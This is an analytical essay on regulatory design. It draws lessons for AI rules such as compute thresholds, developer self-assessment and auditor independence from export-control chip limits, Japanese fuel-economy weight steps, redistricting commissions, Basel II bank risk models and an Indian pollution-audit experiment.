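No AI law is old enough for anyone to have measured how its results depend on who defined its terms. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until that August. Other fields have longer records, and in some, researchers have compared the same companies or auditors under different arrangements.

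Export controls, fuel-economy rules and electoral maps show what happens when someone sets the boundaries of a category. Bank regulation shows what happens when companies measure their own risk against a rule. An experiment in India tested a different way of choosing and paying auditors.

### Chips built to fit an export limit

On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell two of its AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China or Russia. According to Nvidia's filing, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*, the requirement also covered future chips that reached thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100". The government seems to have picked a product it wanted to block, then set the limits near that product's specifications.

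The Commerce Department published general rules in October. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* gives the limits as 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and a chip-to-chip link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. A chip needed a licence under this test only if it reached both. The A100 did, with about 624 trillion operations per second and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

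Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, whose link runs at 400 gigabytes per second, according to its datasheet. In a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, Nvidia said that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit, but declined to say whether it had consulted Commerce.

A slower link matters because developers split the training of a large model across many chips, which constantly exchange results. But the A800 calculated as fast as the A100, so it performed almost as well on a job that fitted on one chip. The rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could choose which limit to stay under.

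Nvidia did the same with the H100, designing a version for China that complied with the controls. Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China* reports that this version, the H800, had about half the original's link speed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later said it had trained V3, one of the strongest open models of its time, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 Commerce dropped the link test and relied on a score called total processing performance (TPP):

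TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

The A800 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, above the new general limit of 4,800. A lower limit of 2,400 applied to many chips, depending on their performance per unit of area. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, about 1% below the lower limit. The rules no longer tested link speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 a link of 900 gigabytes per second, faster than the A100's. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, which is especially useful for running a model after training.

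| Chip | Limit | Chip's figure |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | Link of 600 gigabytes per second (2022) | 400 |
| H20 | TPP of 2,400 (2023) | 2,368 |
| H200 | TPP of 21,000 (2026) | 15,832 |
| AMD's MI325X | TPP of 21,000 (2026) | 20,800 |

Nvidia designed the A800 and H20 to satisfy rules that existed or that it knew were coming. The H200 and MI325X were on sale in the United States before Commerce chose the 2026 limit.

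The Commerce Department was independent of the chip industry when it drew its export categories, but Nvidia could still redesign its products to avoid them. An AI developer could respond similarly to a compute threshold by stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations or moving some of the work into a stage that the rule doesn't count. If crossing the threshold only meant publishing a report, though, the developer would have less reason to avoid it than Nvidia, which faced the loss of a large market.

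Chips are also easier to check than training compute. A customer can measure a chip's link speed, while a developer's compute count depends on records that outsiders rarely see. Officials noticed the A800 within weeks and changed the rule to cover it within a year. They might take much longer to notice a developer that kept its models just below 10^26 operations.

### Whose interests shaped the latest chip limit

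In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20 as well, but that summer it agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. President Trump went further on December 8, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 and AMD the MI325X in China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra.

The formal rule followed on January 15, 2026. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. The change applies only to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. In the rule, the bureau names the H200 and MI325X as examples but does not explain why it chose either limit.

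The numbers were probably chosen to fit particular products. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post from a technology vendor, gives AMD's MI325X a score of 20,800, about 1% below the limit. A limit of 16,000 would have admitted Nvidia's H200 but excluded the MI325X. Officials may have wanted to treat the two American companies equally, or AMD may have asked them to. The public record doesn't show which, but both companies gained.

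The government also stood to gain, since a 25% fee would bring it $2.5 billion on every $10 billion of sales. The administration that judges the security risk therefore also collects money when it approves a sale, though that doesn't prove the fee changed anyone's judgment. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the bureau, argued that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem," as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. There is a serious case that Chinese developers who depend on American chips are less of a threat than those who build their own. But the H200 scores nearly seven times as high as the H20, which officials had restricted only nine months earlier, so a reader would expect the rule to explain what had changed.

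The rule protects American buyers by requiring exporters to show that sales to China won't delay orders from customers in the United States, and by capping shipments of a chip to China at 50% of shipments to American customers. It also applies only to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it was published. These conditions would stop Nvidia from building another A800, because a chip made only for China would have no American sales and its cap would therefore be zero.

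Legislators writing AI rules could copy that approach by making an exemption depend on something a company has other reasons to do, so that designing a product to avoid the rule becomes expensive.

The bureau took more care over the independence of the testing laboratory than over where the limits came from. A laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial interest in any party to the sale, must confirm each shipment's specifications, though it can do this by testing a sample. Nobody had seriously disputed the H200's specifications. It was harder to say whether 21,000 was a safe limit, but the bureau used its exemption from public notice and comment, so outsiders had no formal chance to question the limit before the rule took effect.

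### Japanese cars that gained weight

Chip exports offer only a few products to examine. Economists can study the same behaviour across thousands of Japanese cars, because Japan's fuel-economy target falls in steps as vehicles get heavier. If one step is at 1,200 kilograms, a carmaker with a 1,190-kilogram model can get an easier target by adding 10 kilograms, even though the extra weight makes the car burn more fuel.

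Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined data on all new vehicles sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. They looked for bunching, an unusual number of vehicles just past each step, and found more than twice as many at the steps as at neighbouring weights. When the government moved the steps in 2009, the bunches moved with them, which makes it hard to attribute the pattern to engineering or buyers' tastes.

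The economists estimated the size of the effect by comparing the actual distribution of weights with the smooth one they would expect without the steps. They concluded that carmakers had made 10% of vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars are more dangerous to other people on the road, and a rough calculation put the resulting cost at about $1 billion a year. The data count each version of a car once, however many people bought it, so 10% of versions could be a larger or smaller share of the cars on the road.

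The version published in 2018 also reports that weight increased in response to the rules. Neither version suggests that carmakers lied. The cars weighed what the manufacturers reported, so a more independent inspector would have made no difference. The problem came from how the government drew the categories, and Ito and Sallee note that its method of choosing them was "not transparent".

The government did have a reason to use weight, since a single target for every car would cost much more to meet for a large car than for a small one. In simulations, the economists found that weight-based targets worked better than a uniform target if companies couldn't trade credits for exceeding it. A uniform target with trading worked better still, because it spread the cost without rewarding extra weight.

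Compute thresholds and revenue tests are proxies too, but the incentive is the opposite, since an AI company would usually want to stay below them. Research on firm size is therefore a closer comparison for revenue tests, and its results are mixed. Ito and Sallee cite evidence that livestock farms shrank to avoid stricter federal rules, but they also cite a study of the Clean Air Act that did not find companies changing their size to avoid regulation.

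Researchers could use the bunching method on AI. If developers were avoiding California's threshold, an unusual number of models should fall just below 10^26 operations and few just above. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models were below that number, but this alone doesn't suggest avoidance, because smaller models are cheaper to run and sell. The test would need exact operation counts, which are mostly unpublished, for many models from several companies, including models trained before the law.

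The choice of feature can also favour companies whose governments negotiated the rule, even if the resulting category is consistent on paper. According to Ito and Sallee, some argue that the United States based its fuel standards on vehicle size to help Detroit's carmakers. Europe's weight-based rules are said to have favoured German companies over French and Italian ones. These are reported suspicions, as is the claim that France and Germany wanted an AI threshold high enough to spare Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

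### Electoral maps and the effect of a commission

Electoral districts allow a more direct comparison between definitions set by interested parties and those set by independent bodies. American states redraw their districts after each ten-year census. A party that controls the map can pack its opponents' voters into a few districts and spread its own across many, winning more seats with the same number of votes. Most state legislatures draw the maps, but Arizona, California, Colorado and Michigan have given the job to independent commissions.

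*The Causes and Consequences of Gerrymandering* (Stephanopoulos, 2018) compared the partisan tilt of congressional and state house maps since 1972. A party that controlled the process alone gained a large advantage, while other arrangements had small and inconsistent effects. This suggests that the most important step is to stop one interested party from drawing the map alone. It is much less clear that a commission does better than a legislature where the parties have to compromise.

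Findings on competition are more mixed. Carson, Crespin and Williamson (2014) found some evidence that elections were more competitive under maps drawn by commissions and courts. But Henderson, Hamel and Goldzimer (2018), in *Gerrymandering Incumbency*, found that independent mapmakers protected sitting politicians about as much as legislatures did. States that choose to have a commission may also already differ from other states in ways that affect their elections.

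Public trust is harder to measure than seats. In a Politico poll in August 2025, Californians preferred by nearly two to one to have their redistricting commission draw maps rather than the legislature. That November, about 64% of voters approved a map drawn by Democrats to replace the commission's congressional map through 2030, after Texas Republicans had redrawn theirs. These results are compatible, because voters can trust the commission and still not want their side to be the only one that uses one. They also show that public support may not protect an independent definer once a rival gains by not having one.

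All this evidence about drawing categories applies only partly to AI. Electoral mapmakers have detailed voting records and can predict quite well who will gain from a boundary, but someone setting a compute threshold knows less about which companies will be above it in three years. Mapmakers also face a natural opponent in the other party, while the people who might suffer from a badly drawn AI category have no comparable organisation.

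The findings about sitting politicians are probably the most useful for AI. Democrats and Republicans disagree about who should win, but incumbents in both parties like safe seats. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other but share an interest in rules that a newcomer would find difficult. Engineers from rival companies could favor such rules in the working groups under California's SB 813, where they help choose standards.

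### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Until 2007, German rules sorted loans into broad groups and set a fixed capital requirement for each. The Basel II reform then let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

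The bank case is the closest match to AI developers that classify their own models, because the bank's own estimate determined how strict a rule it faced. But regulators had more control over banks than they have over AI developers. They wrote the formula that turned an estimate into a capital requirement, and they approved each bank's models, which the bank had to have used internally for at least three years.

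*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the central bank's records of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 adopted the new method, but they held about half the loans. They moved their loans to it in stages, as regulators approved the models for each portfolio, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose estimates affected its capital and others whose estimates did not.

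The economists looked at companies that borrowed from at least two of these banks. One bank might have already moved its loan to the new method while another was waiting for approval, but both estimated the chance that the company would default in the next year. For the same company in the same year, the reported chance was 22 to 29% lower when the estimate affected the bank's capital.

The effect on capital was smaller but still substantial. The requirement is

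capital = 8% × risk weight × loan,

where the risk weight rises with the estimated chance of default. At the median estimate of 0.38%, a bank would need about €5.2 million of capital for an unsecured loan of €100 million. Correcting for the bias would raise that to between €5.9 million and €6.1 million.

Actual defaults support the same conclusion. Loans under the new method defaulted more often than the banks' other loans, even though their average estimated chance of default was lower, at 1.8% against 2.6%. The gap between estimated and actual defaults was largest among the loans that banks rated safest. For the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average chance of default of 0.06%, but about 0.53% defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have increased the required capital for the unsecured part of loans under the new method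 by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

Banks did not underestimate the risk of loans under the old method, which makes honest forecasting errors a less likely explanation for the bias. The data begin during a financial crisis, which could have caused such errors, but the crisis affected both groups of loans. The bias was also larger at banks that were short of capital and so had more to gain from a low estimate. Banks charged higher interest on loans under the new method, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9% under the old one, which suggests that their lending staff knew about risks that didn't appear in the reports.

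The economists don't accuse the banks of fraud. Estimates for existing loans did not fall significantly when those loans moved to the new method. The larger errors were in loans made after the reform, so banks may have stopped recording unfavourable impressions of new borrowers, or given them less weight, neither of which would have required anyone to enter a false number. The approved models ranked borrowers in roughly the right order of risk, slightly better than the other models did, but they placed too many borrowers at the safe end.

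An AI developer could make the same mistake. Its tests might correctly show that a new model is more dangerous than the last one, while its staff find reasons to keep both below the threshold. Developers also usually write the threshold themselves, which German banks couldn't do. OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical is evidence against such a bias, but it is one case, while Behn and colleagues looked for bias in tens of thousands of loans.

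AI regulators won't have anything like those default records, but they could still use two parts of the method. They could have several teams assess the same model, as evaluators proposed in their September letter, and they could compare what a developer tells officials with what it tells customers and investors. If a developer advertised a model as an expert hacker while reporting modest cyber abilities to officials, the advertisement would serve the same purpose as the banks' interest rates.

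The reform also gave large banks most of the benefit, because only they could afford the systems the new method required. They increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the old rules. A safety regime that rewards sophisticated internal testing could similarly favour large AI developers over smaller ones, even if its designers wanted only better measurement.

### Pollution auditors who no longer depended on the plant

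The German study shows bias but doesn't test a remedy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tests one in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as AI developers generally do now.

Under the existing rules, auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for a false report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of most plants cost considerably more. Many auditors apparently weren't taking all the measurements.

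The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants around two cities. They randomly put about half the plants under new rules for two years and left the others as they were. The new rules made four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees
- engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning
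- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in smoke, they reported 93% of plants as compliant, but repeat measurements found that 59% were over the limit. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a plant would look compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

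The new rules made a false report of compliance about 80% less likely. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups and reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't be due simply to better auditors joining the scheme. Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

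This is the strongest evidence in any of these fields, because the new rules applied to randomly chosen plants. The experiment changed how checkers were chosen and treated but kept the pollution limits the same, so it can't show whether an independent body would have set better limits.

The Gujarat experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Duflo and colleagues found some non-randomized evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped on its own. They argue that the changes support one another. A fixed fee does little if a plant can secretly pay the auditor more, and repeat measurements do little if a lenient auditor still attracts more clients. A government that assigned AI auditors but didn't check their work would adopt only part of what worked in Gujarat.

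The rest of the Gujarat scheme would be difficult to copy for AI. Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, while few organisations can examine a frontier model. Pollution readings also have units and a standard method, so two engineers should get similar numbers a few days apart, whereas two AI testers may disagree because they chose different tasks or tools. A repeat test could still catch an auditor who had skipped work or misreported a result, if the developer kept the same version of the model available and gave both testers the same access.

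The emissions result also depended on Gujarat's regulator, which received the audits and could close a plant or cut off its electricity. It had disconnected about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, so managers had good reason to care what an honest auditor would report. Under California's AB 1405, by contrast, the state may never see the auditor's report.
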